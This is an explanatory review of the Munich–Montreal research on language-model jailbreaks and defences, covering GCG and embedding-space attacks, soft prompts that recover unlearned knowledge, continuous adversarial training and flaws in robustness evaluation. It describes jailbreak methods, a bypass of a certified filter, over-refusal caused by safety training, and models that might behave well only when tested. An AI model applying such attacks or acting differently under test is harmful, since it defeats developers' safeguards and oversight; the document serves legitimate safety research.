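# Tim Beyer's work within the Günnemann–Schwinn research on the adversarial robustness of language models

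## The group's first attacks and its training defence, 2023–2024

Tim Beyer is a machine-learning researcher at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) who studies how to measure the adversarial robustness of language models, meaning how hard it is to make a model depart from its intended behaviour by changing its input. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as requests for malicious software. Since 2023, researchers have published many ways to get around that training and fewer ways to reinforce it. Beyer's papers are about how to tell which of these methods work.

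Beyer belongs to Stephan Günnemann's Data Analytics and Machine Learning Group at the Technical University of Munich. The university lists Leo Schwinn as a current member of the group and Simon Geisler as a former one. Schwinn joined as a postdoctoral researcher in November 2023 and is now a lecturer. According to Munich NLP's announcement of the talk *Adversarial Threats and defenses in LLMs*, Schwinn is also a visiting researcher with Gauthier Gidel at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal.

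Beyer wrote none of the attack and training papers of 2023 and 2024. Schwinn, Günnemann, Gidel and David Dobre of Mila wrote the first, and Sophie Xhonneux, also of Mila, joined them for the second. Geisler led a separate attack paper from Munich. Xhonneux led the paper on a training defence, with Günnemann, Gidel, Schwinn and Alessandro Sordoni of Microsoft Research. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, has no entry for Beyer before 2025. In March 2025, Beyer, Xhonneux, Geisler, Gidel, Schwinn and Günnemann co-wrote *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*.

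### Tokens, embeddings and attacks

Software first cuts a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a long list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and uses these embeddings to compute a probability for every possible next token. Choosing one, appending it to the text and repeating the process produces a reply.

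An adversarial attack, or jailbreak, is an input designed to make a model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the model gives an answer counted as harmful. In early papers, researchers counted an answer as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrases. In many later ones, they use a judge, a second language model that decides whether the answer is harmful.

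An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. A commercial chatbot usually accepts little other than text. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its user can also read and change the numbers inside it, including its embeddings.

The standard attack on text is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG appends tokens to a harmful request and swaps them one at a time, looking for a combination that makes the model likely to open its reply by agreeing to help, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The search is slow because the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would help most, but no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". The attacker can therefore use the gradient only to pick promising swaps, and has to run the model on hundreds of candidates at each step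 to find out which of them helps. Beyer and colleagues calculate that an attack on a single request at default settings takes 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model) and 500 backward passes (gradient calculations).

Embeddings avoid this problem because they are vectors of real numbers. An attacker who has the model's weights can move all the embeddings slightly in the direction of the gradient, then repeat the step.

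### Attacking the vectors

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models: Old and New Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) is mostly a warning against repeating the history of image recognition, where researchers spent a decade proposing defences that others soon broke, often with attacks that already existed when the defence came out. To help avoid this, the paper lists what a test on language models should state: which parts of the input the attacker may change, how many tokens, towards what goal, and whether in text or in embeddings.

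As an example, Schwinn and colleagues attacked a defence that Aounon Kumar and colleagues had published with a mathematical guarantee. In this defence, a second model checks every substring of the input and blocks the request if any of them is a harmful instruction. The guarantee assumes that the input contains a harmful instruction. Schwinn and colleagues instead combined an innocuous instruction with an optimised string that elicited the harmful output, and the checking model flagged neither. The work took them less than a day. They showed a single case, without access to the original code, so the result doesn't establish a failure rate, but it does show that the guarantee doesn't cover attacks without an explicit harmful instruction.

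The embedding-space attack needed very little computation. Against Llama2-7b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, Schwinn and colleagues obtained the agreeable opening for 100% of the requests in a standard set, with an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. The 100% refers only to how the replies began, and some of them then derailed and repeated the same phrase.

Such an attack produces a soft prompt, a set of optimised input vectors that need not correspond to any text. Nobody can type these vectors into a chatbot, and they do not transfer between models because each model has its own embedding space. These limits are the obvious objection to treating the attack as a threat. Schwinn and colleagues reply that spreading misinformation or dangerous instructions requires only a good enough open-weight model, not a commercial interface. The reply is fair but limited, because a person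 who holds the weights can also remove the safety training by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on harmful examples.

The follow-up paper, *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), compared soft prompts with fine-tuning. It optimised one "universal" soft prompt on a quarter of a set of harmful requests and tested it on the rest. Fine-tuning Llama2 for 50 iterations gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.8%. The soft prompt reached that level after 30 iterations and 93.6% after 90, and it used less memory. Soft prompts fitted to individual requests reached 100% on nearly every model and setting, but this counted a request as a success if any reply during the optimisation complied. In one comparison, counting only the first reply with the agreeable opening lowered the rate from 100% to 68.5%. Success again meant the absence of refusal phrases,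 although three of the four attacked models also produced significantly more toxic text, as measured by a separate classifier. The paper does not establish whether the answers were correct.

### Recovering "unlearned" knowledge

The same paper also used the attack to test machine unlearning, which edits a trained model to remove certain information without retraining it from scratch. Schwinn and colleagues tested a public version of Llama2 that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books, using 55 questions they wrote about the books. The original model answered 19 questions correctly (34.5%), and the unlearned model answered 2 (3.6%). Under the best embedding attack, the unlearned model answered 17 (30.9%).

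The target openings contained no answers, and a soft prompt fitted to a quarter of the questions still scored 28.6% on the rest, so the attack was drawing on information in the model. But the comparison with the original model favours the attack, because the original model had one try at each question, while the attack got credit if any of many replies was right, including some decoded from the network's intermediate layers. Sampling 100 replies per question without an attack already scored 27.8%, so repeated sampling alone could recover much of the "deleted" knowledge.

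On TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, the attack raised the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.26–0.28 to 0.49–0.54.

Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, object that soft prompts are too powerful to be evidence of what a model remembers. Extracting a given TOFU answer took about three optimised vectors, whether the model had learned the facts, had learned and then unlearned them, or had never seen them. A single vector could make a model output 150 random characters, and ten could produce more than 400, so the attacker can in effect write the answer into the prompt.

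This objection applies less to the 2024 results, because the attack there worked somewhat differently. Chen and colleagues optimised towards the exact text they wanted to recover, whereas Schwinn and colleagues optimised towards an opening that did not reveal the answer and also tested on questions the attack had not been optimised on. That makes it much less likely that the attack itself supplied the answers. The Harry Potter result therefore holds up fairly well. The TOFU scores are more open to doubt, since a soft prompt that merely gets a model to attempt an answer might also raise word overlap. Measuring that effect would require testing a model that never saw the invented authors. In the published version, Chen and colleagues write more cautiously that such attacks "can be" inadequate. Haokun Chen, the critique's first author, also led *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*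 (2025), which cites the 2024 result as a demonstration that unlearned knowledge can be recovered.

### Back to text

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that uses continuous optimisation for speed but still produces real text. Each position in the prompt can hold a blend of tokens, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. After every gradient step, one projection adjusts the blend so that the shares are non-negative and add up to one, and a second pushes it towards a few tokens. The attack then takes the token with the largest share in each position, tests the resulting text, and keeps the best found so far.

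With 60 seconds per prompt on the model Vicuna, the attack succeeded on 87% of requests, against 83% for GCG. It needed up to ten times less computation than GCG to reach equal results. The timing favours it somewhat, because it ran on 25 prompts in parallel and the paper divides the time among them. Geisler and colleagues also note that working text appears much harder to find than working vectors. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reuses the method with a different objective. Geisler and colleagues had also recommended using attacks that need little computation to train more robust models.

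### Continuous adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks a model while it is learning and teaches it to withstand the attack. For language models, the leading method was R2D2, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, which generates GCG strings during training and so requires the computation that GCG does. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model attacked only with perturbed vectors during training would also resist attacks made of words. Their method is called continuous adversarial training (CAT).

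Each training step has an attack inside it. Given a harmful request x and a harmful reply to it, the algorithm adds a small vector to the embedding of every token in x and adjusts these vectors over ten gradient steps to make the harmful reply as probable as possible. No single vector may grow longer than a fixed radius ε, which the authors set relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. The earlier soft prompts had no such limit. With δ standing for the perturbation found, the algorithm then changes the model's weights so as to lower

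log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary question).

The first term of the training loss makes the harmful reply less likely under attack, and the second makes a refusal more likely. The third, the utility loss, is computed on ordinary conversations. Without it, a model can keep the first two terms low by refusing everything.

Suppose that under attack the harmful reply has probability 0.20 and the refusal 0.30. The first two terms sum to log(0.20/0.30), about −0.41. If training lowers the harmful reply to 0.01 and raises the refusal to 0.90, they sum to log(0.01/0.90), about −4.50. This sum has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero. In early trials, models trained to keep lowering it stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore nearly switch off each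 term once it passes a threshold. With their usual thresholds, this would happen in the example when the refusal reaches a probability of about 0.61 and when the harmful reply falls to about 0.007.

CAPO, a variant of CAT, leaves out the ordinary conversations. It adapts a method for learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and compares the model under attack with a frozen copy of the original that receives the unperturbed request. Training aims to raise the odds of a refusal over a harmful reply to a set multiple of the frozen copy's odds. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the actual and target odds. The paper sets the multiple to e², about 7.4. If the frozen copy gives the refusal a probability of 0.30 and the harmful reply 0.20, its odds are 1.5 and the target is about 11. The probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01 in the CAT example would give odds of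 90, which is above the target, so CAPO would push the odds back down.

### What CAT achieved in 2024

The authors trained five open-weight models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. AutoDAN evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. A judge counted the successful attacks. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests, such as one for a story, that the model answered. A low number means over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests because they look harmful.

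| Model | GCG ASR (%) | AutoDAN ASR (%) | PAIR ASR (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| with CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| with CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemma-2B | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| with CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| with CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| with CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Llama2-7B | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 |
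| with CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Zephyr-7B | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| with CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| with R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |

(The paper's full results label the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but its text and its list of training settings treat it as CAT. The text also gives R2D2's PAIR figure as 40%, not 60%.)

The answer to the research question was therefore yes, with exceptions. GCG lost most of its effectiveness on every model. PAIR, whose attacks are fluent rewordings, lost none on Phi-3 with CAT and little on Mistral. The paper calls Phi-3 with CAPO completely robust, which is true of the three attacks in the table, but a prompt padded with 64 examples of compliance still worked on 17.5% of requests. Unlimited embedding attacks still broke every trained model, so the method offers little protection against someone who has the weights. The perturbations seem to be what helps, because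 running the CAPO procedure on Gemma and Phi-3 without them changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, which is one prompt.

One prompt affects the results that much because the tests used only 40. Beyer and colleagues later cited the use of 40 prompts as an example of too small a sample.

The training clearly takes less computation than R2D2. One attack during training takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 in R2D2. The paper's headline figure, a 299-fold reduction in computation for training as a whole, matches its total for CAPO, which is about 553,000 passes compared with R2D2's 165.6 million. CAT takes 234,000 passes, roughly 708 times fewer than R2D2.

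Xhonneux and colleagues reported that such training can make a model refuse harmless requests. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered both that request and a dangerous one when they were phrased politely. It had learned to associate refusal with commands, which make up most of the training set. Common benchmarks miss this because they leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn in a conversation. On the paper's set of harmless requests, the CAT version of Zephyr scored 99% and the R2D2 version 42.5%. The gap was smaller in another of the paper's tests, which used 5,700 general-knowledge questions with the chat template switched on. The CAT version refused 217 of them and the R2D2 version 308, while the original model refused none.

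The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between models' robustness to continuous attacks and their robustness to GCG. The p-value is consistent with only four data points, so this was at most a hint, but Beyer took up the idea in 2025 as a way to predict robustness with little compute.

### Later work on the method

CAT became a common baseline, and the Munich researchers themselves proposed a successor in 2026 after finding weaknesses in it. Why it worked at all had remained unexplained. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first theory, for a much simpler object: a linear transformer that reads N solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the next answer. They train it with perturbed embeddings and then let an attacker alter the last M examples in the input itself, each by at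 most ρ. Up to constant factors, they prove that the error under attack is at most

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training radius ε makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller. Training in one space thus helps in the other, at least on paper. But this is a ceiling on the error, and a lower ceiling does not prove a lower error. The singular values are also those of the trained model, so they may themselves change with ε. As an account of chatbots the theorem is an analogy, if a suggestive one.

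Fu and Wang's new tests, which used six models and 100 harmful requests with five tries each, are more informative for anyone thinking of using CAT. GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4% on Mistral-7B and from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna. PAIR's success rate on Mistral, which had barely dropped in the 2024 paper, fell from 56% to 12.2%. But answer quality also fell sharply. When answers were compared with those of a fixed older model, Mistral's win rate dropped from 91% to 16% and Vicuna's from 77% to 37%, whereas the 2024 paper had found Mistral losing less than four points on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Fu and Wang used a newer Mistral and somewhat different training settings, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but a model's conversation can get much worse while its multiple-choice score changes little.

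Based on the bound, they proposed a penalty that keeps the singular values close together. It raised Vicuna's win rate back to 65%, with a slightly higher attack success rate, and Mistral's to 29%. On Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the win rate to 30%, compared with 46% for plain CAT.

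## Two position papers on how the field measures robustness, early 2025

Results from different papers on adversarial robustness are often hard to compare, as Fu and Wang's are with the 2024 results. In early 2025 the Munich and Montreal researchers addressed this problem in two position papers, which argue for a change in how a field works rather than present a new method. Schwinn led the February paper, without Beyer. Beyer led the March paper, a revised version of which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. Schwinn, Xhonneux, Gidel and Günnemann co-wrote both.

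### The case for simpler tests

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that robustness is hard to measure because research on jailbreaks aims at both robustness and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developer intends. To score an attack, a researcher has to decide whether the model's reply is harmful. That is a question about alignment and often has no agreed answer, so the measure of robustness is ambiguous too. Image recognition didn't have this problem, because an attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label changes, for example from "cat" to "dog", and a program can check that.

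They also object to evaluations that other researchers cannot reproduce, and to the prestige of record success rates against proprietary models. A company can change its chatbot at any time, so researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment on it a year later.

Schwinn and colleagues propose splitting the goal into smaller problems with clearer measures of success. Researchers could study narrow harms that they can check without a judge, or use proxy tasks, such as one in which an attacker tries to extract a key that the model has to keep hidden. Comparing the output with the key shows whether the attack worked, so nobody has to decide how dangerous an answer is. They also want academic researchers to work on open models and to share leaderboards and standard benchmarks.

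They themselves raise the objection that such tasks are far from real threats, since a model might guard a key perfectly and still explain how to build a weapon. They reply that narrow tests should complement broad assessments, not replace them. That is a good answer for a researcher comparing two training methods, but it gives little help to a company deciding whether a model is safe to release.

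Schwinn and colleagues promised a retrospective after one year, which made it due in February 2026. It does not appear on the preprint server that hosts the original paper, but it may have been published elsewhere.

### Too few test requests

Beyer and colleagues accept the broad goal and look for errors in how researchers measure progress towards it. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* examines each stage of an evaluation, from choosing the test requests to running the attack and judging the answers.

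Most public test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests. HarmBench, one of the most common, has 400, and StrongREJECT has 313. Beyer and colleagues treat each request as a trial that succeeds with some unknown probability, so a standard formula gives the range of probabilities compatible with a result. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the best estimate of its success rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Another attack that scores 43% on the same number of requests may be just as good.

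Their examples of small samples include two from the group's own work, the 40 requests in the CAT paper and the 100 that Geisler and colleagues used. If half the attacks succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.34 to 0.66 for 40 requests and 0.40 to 0.60 for 100. The 70-point drop in GCG's success rate on Mistral after CAT is far too large to be chance. But PAIR's drop on Gemma, from 27.5% to 15%, is a change from only 11 successes to 6. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.17, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the two models were equally robust, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in six.

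Researchers use small samples because attacks take a lot of compute. Even PAIR, which needs far less than GCG, can take about 60,000 forward passes per request. But when every team picks its own subset, later teams have to rerun all the earlier methods on the subset they choose, so the field may use more compute overall. In the 2026 version of the paper, Beyer and colleagues propose that each new dataset include a small fixed portion for quick experiments, while the full set remains the standard for a paper's main claims. They acknowledge that if reviewers start accepting results from the small portion, researchers will have no reason to run the full set.

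They also want test requests to look more like real use. Current requests are mostly short, repetitive, single-turn and in English. Beyer and colleagues think this helps explain why simple tricks, such as translating a request or putting it in the past tense, have worked on models that did well in tests. They suggest longer conversations, more languages and examples from real chat logs. They are unsure how to add languages, since the people who build a dataset need to speak them and most judges were trained on English text.

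Tests of over-refusal have a different weakness. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, including one about stabbing a balloon to make it pop, but some larger collections contain ambiguous prompts, such as a request for help writing a phishing-like email to understand the warning signs. A model that refuses this request may only be following its developer's rules. Beyer and colleagues see the technical aim of alignment as making a model follow whatever rules its developer chose, and they treat choosing those rules as a separate matter. They therefore want sets of harmful requests to include only those that most developers would forbid.

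### Small errors in the attack

The paper's clearest case study concerns the blank-space token that Llama 2 generates at the start of each reply, which disappears when software converts the tokens back into text. If a researcher leaves this token out of the opening that GCG optimises for, the attack wastes much of its effort on stopping the model from producing it. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 requests from HarmBench, it had succeeded after 250 steps on 63% without the token and 91% with it. The mistake produces no error message, and a researcher who made it would conclude that the model was much safer than it is.

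They then attacked Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of GCG that a careful researcher might use. The versions differed in the chat template, in which tokens the attack could use, and in the numerical precision of the model's weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, lowered it to 47%.

Part of the range from 71% to 85% may be the sampling noise that Beyer and colleagues warn about. They report that a model stored at lower precision had a success rate 14 points lower, but they compare it with a run that also used a different chat template. With the same template, the rates were 71% and 77%, and on 100 requests that gap gives a p-value of about 0.33, though a paired test could be somewhat more sensitive because all versions were tested on the same requests. The effects of the blank token and the system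 prompt are too large to be explained by sampling noise.

Beyer and colleagues found errors in widely used software as well. Some implementations of GCG let the attack use special tokens or combinations of tokens that no typed text could produce, so their results include attacks that nobody could carry out through a chat window. Shared software would prevent many such mistakes, but researchers often find it inflexible or unreliable, and universities give little credit for maintaining it. Beyer and others released their own toolbox, *AdversariaLLM*, in November 2025.

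Comparisons between attacks are often unfair because one attack gets more computation than another. GCG looks slow because it usually runs for a large fixed number of steps, but it reaches substantial success rates with far fewer. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at equal computation or at equal success rates.

Their last point about attacks affects CAT, the group's own defence. Nearly all the openings that benchmarks supply as targets begin with the same agreeable phrase. Beyer and colleagues measured the probability that different models assigned to such an opening after a harmless request for a blog post about a software library. The probabilities varied widely, and several safety-trained models, including one trained with CAT, assigned it an extremely low probability, probably because their training data contained similar phrases. An attack that aims for this phrase may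 then fail against a model that a different attack could break. They make this argument about R2D2, which resists attacks that use the standard openings but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on them less. This may also partly explain why CAT did so much better against GCG than against PAIR on Mistral and Phi-3 in 2024.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Most tests use greedy generation, in which the model always takes the most probable next token and gives one fixed answer per prompt. Real chatbots choose among likely tokens at random, so a model that refuses a prompt under greedy generation may still give harmful answers to it a significant fraction of the time. Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers to each prompt and judging them separately.

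They also want researchers to distinguish attacks that submit one finished prompt from attacks that try many prompts and stop when one works. Every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mistakenly count a harmless answer as harmful. If a judge made this mistake for 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a completely safe model would have a 63% chance of being recorded as broken after 100 attempts.

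Beyer and colleagues reanalysed results from *Deliberative Alignment* to show how much the judge can matter. In that 2024 paper, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their o1 model resisted more harmful requests than existing models while also refusing fewer harmless ones. The reanalysis compares o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two public datasets. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts in the first two rows from a chart.

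| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |
| Harmful prompts resisted, automated judge (StrongREJECT) | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| Harmful prompts resisted, human labels (StrongREJECT) | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The difference in over-refusal is not statistically significant, so the public data alone do not establish an improvement in both safety and over-refusal. The difference in safety looks decisive with the automated judge but nearly disappears with human labels, because the judge understated robustness by 11.1 percentage points for Claude and 4.5 for o1. These results don't show that the two models were equally good, since 250 prompts are too few to detect a modest difference. Beyer and colleagues also say that the original conclusion remains well supported, because OpenAI had tested on larger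 internal datasets, which academic researchers can't access.

The largest case study compares two popular judges, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks against 25 models and had both judges assess the resulting 5,269,564 answers. Success rates were lower under StrongREJECT's judge, as they expected from its stricter definition of a successful jailbreak. The difference between the judges varied by up to 25 percentage points between attacks and up to 24 between models, and it varied considerably even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. Because the difference is not constant, the choice of judge can change which defence looks best.

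Some attack runs did not finish, but this matters little for comparing two judges on the same answers. A more serious gap is that nobody labelled the answers by hand, so the study shows that at least one judge is wrong, but not which one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) later tested judges against human labels. Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers report results from more than one judge, check around 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence, and always report over-refusal alongside safety.

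Their own experiments don't meet all of these standards. They used greedy generation throughout, and the two studies of GCG used only the first 100 requests in HarmBench. This was enough to show that a blank token matters.

### Arguments for leaving things as they are

Beyer and colleagues also discuss at length the case for small datasets, which make research faster and keep it open to people without much computing power. Andriushchenko and colleagues needed only 50 requests to show that attacks tailored to a particular model can succeed nearly every time. On a general-knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions, 100 well-chosen ones can be enough to predict a model's score reliably. These points are reasonable, and they suggest that large datasets are needed mainly when the difference between two methods is small, as it is for many published improvements.

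Judges may also already be as good as is currently possible, since language is ambiguous, no set of rules will cover every case, and researchers keep improving the judges they have. A more radical view is that researchers should study what happens inside a model instead of testing its answers, because a capable model might behave well only when it detects a test.

A weak defence looks the same as a strong one until somebody finds the right attack, as happened so often in image recognition. This makes it harder to be optimistic that robustness research will advance despite bad measurements, as image generation did. Image generators improved rapidly while researchers relied on scores that often disagreed with human perception, but anyone could see when a generated picture was poor.

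The 2026 version adds a section on incentives. Beyer and colleagues want conferences to add requirements for each subfield to their reviewing guidelines, and they want reviewers to reject papers that ignore those requirements. They expect researchers to take specific checklists more seriously than the general ones some conferences already have.

### Can tests be both simple and realistic?

Both position papers argue for results that others can reproduce and compare, but they differ on what to test. Schwinn and colleagues want narrower tasks with unambiguous answers, while Beyer and colleagues want larger datasets with longer and more varied conversations. The 2026 version of Beyer's paper does not cite Schwinn's, although the two papers share authors.

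The conflict between the two papers does not extend to dataset size, because a researcher can generate thousands of keys for models to hide and check the results with almost no effort. Simple tests would make it easier to get the narrow confidence intervals that Beyer and colleagues want. Their definition of robustness also allows such tests, because a developer may well instruct a model to keep something secret, and an attack that extracts it makes the model depart from its intended behaviour.

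Realism is harder to reconcile with simplicity. After a long conversation in Turkish about a chemical process, a person or an automated judge has to decide whether the answers were harmful, and the case studies show that automated judges are unreliable. More realistic tests depend more on these judges. Simple tests avoid this problem, but they don't prevent errors in the attack itself, such as a missing blank token, which would distort a test with hidden keys just as much.

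Researchers can therefore use both approaches, with simple tests to compare methods and realistic ones to estimate how a model will behave in use. This depends on whether success on one kind of test predicts success on the other. If models that guard keys well also resist harmful requests, simple tests could replace much of the expensive realistic testing. Otherwise, the simple tests could become another benchmark that researchers optimise for its own sake.

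### A more pessimistic view

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which also appeared at ICML in 2026. A workshop version had the milder title *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They compare current work with a decade of research on image classifiers, where the standard problem allowed attackers to change each pixel only slightly. Resisting such changes was necessary but not sufficient for security, and it gave researchers a shared problem, which they still haven't solved.

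Attacks on language models have no comparable limit. An attacker can write anything, and some attacks also alter the model's weights. It is also unclear what should count as an attack, since asking a model to repeat a harmful text produces harmful output without revealing a new weakness. The worst case is harder to find too, because skilled people still found better attacks on language models than algorithms did, whereas automated attacks beat humans against image classifiers. A defence that withstands every automated attack may therefore still fail against a skilled person. Rando and colleagues regard existing defences as ad hoc methods whose security nobody can quantify, including adversarial training on a model's internal representations, which is closely related to CAT.

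They share Beyer's worries about judges and add a case in which the error is systematic. A developer could build the judge into a defence and block every answer it considers harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score, even on the answers the judge gets wrong.

The title is stronger than the argument supports. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they doubt that models have become much safer in the worst case. They also warn that poor evaluations make progress difficult to track, which leaves open the possibility that some has occurred. They consider the objection that the problems are harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They answer that researchers can expose a real danger without precisely defining harm, but should choose a formal problem with a clear measure of success if they want to advance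 scientific understanding.

On scientific work, Rando and colleagues side with Schwinn and colleagues, but they disagree with Beyer and colleagues about what an evaluation should find out. Beyer and colleagues want to know how well a model withstands practical attacks that someone could find in a reasonable time, and they say explicitly that they are not concerned with whether any input could break it. Better datasets, software and judges would improve that measurement. Rando and colleagues argue that the worst case matters more as models become more capable, because a single rare success could then do serious harm. Even a flawless test with the known attacks would not measure that risk.

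## Beyer's measuring tools, 2025

Beyer and colleagues had asked for larger test sets, several answers to each prompt, comparisons at equal computation and better shared software. In 2025, Beyer led three projects that make such testing easier or reduce the computation it needs. One came out in February, a few weeks before the position paper.

### Predicting expensive attacks from cheap tests

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025), Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues tested whether a few minutes of computing can predict the result of several days of attacks. For the longer test, they combined six existing attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and a collection of handwritten jailbreaks. Together these produce 727 prompts for each harmful request, and the attacker succeeds if any of them works. They ran the attacks with 300 requests on 33 open-weight models, about a third of which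 were snapshots of one Llama 3 model at different stages of safety training. An answer counted as harmful only if two judges agreed, because a single judge would have many chances to err over more than seven million attempts.

One request takes 1,731 seconds on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, so a single model takes about six days.

The paper compares this with three faster tests. Direct prompting sends the harmful request unchanged. Prefilling writes the first words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. The third is the group's own embedding-space attack. Direct prompting and prefilling each take about a second per request, or about 5 minutes for 300 requests. The embedding-space attack takes about five seconds per request, or about 25 minutes for 300. The advertised thousandfold saving therefore holds for the one-second tests, but the embedding-space attack saves a factor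 of about 350.

In the preprint, the best linear correlation between a low-compute test and the full set of attacks was 0.87, and the best rank correlation was 0.94. In the later version, presented at an ICLR 2025 workshop, Beyer and colleagues give 0.86 and 0.97. The preprint's two figures come from different tests. The 0.94 is for direct prompting, in a comparison across model families. Direct prompting had a small linear correlation there, so the 0.87 must come from the embedding-space attack.

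A linear correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line. If it is high, a researcher can estimate the success rate of the full set of attacks from that of direct prompting, which takes less compute. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. If direct prompting succeeds on 1%, 2% and 4% of requests for three models, and the full set of attacks succeeds on 40%, 80% and 85%, the rank correlation is a perfect 1. Yet between the first two models, a 1-point rise with direct prompting corresponds to a 40-point rise with the full set, while between the last two, a 2-point rise corresponds to only 5 points.

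A high rank correlation therefore helps a researcher choose the more robust of two models, but not decide whether either is safe or how much more robust one is. It also doesn't guarantee that every pair is ordered correctly. Kendall's τ, another rank measure, was 0.83 for direct prompting, so about eleven in twelve pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The wrongly ordered pairs were probably models of similar robustness. The correlation could also weaken if developers began to train models to improve their direct prompting scores. A model trained to refuse the exact wording of the public test requests would get a better score without being any harder to jailbreak.

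Direct prompting also needs many requests because its success rate was generally below 5%, except on models that the full set of attacks broke almost every time. If a model complies with 1% of plain requests, a test with 50 requests has a 60% chance of recording no success, and several models may then tie at zero. With 300 requests, the chance falls to about 5%. Beyer and colleagues found that the embedding-space attack ranked models better than direct prompting with fewer than 50 requests, but worse with more. They expect this threshold to rise as models become more robust.

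The CAT paper had hinted at this use of embedding-space attacks in 2024. The larger study supports the idea but makes it less impressive, because asking the models directly usually ranks them better. The embedding-space attack still gives better estimates of how high the success rate will be. Its vectors can't be typed into a chatbot, but this doesn't matter when the attack is used for measurement.

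The tests may be most useful during training. Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence by Zou and colleagues that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output, and tested it after different numbers of steps. All three low-compute tests tracked the result of the compute-heavy attacks fairly well. A developer could use one of them to decide when to stop training, then run the six days of attacks only on the final model. Nearly all the models were small, and Beyer and colleagues say the result needs checking on larger ones and with other attacks.

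### From one answer to many

*Fast Proxies* used greedy generation, so each prompt had one answer. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, had already worked out how little one answer can establish. They draw n answers at random, count the harmful ones and calculate an upper limit on the probability that the next answer will be harmful. If none of the n answers is harmful, the 95% limit is

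1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For one harmless answer this is 95%, which is almost uninformative. It falls to about 3% for 100 harmless answers and 0.3% for 1,024. The formula works for any distribution of the model's answers, but it assumes a perfect judge.

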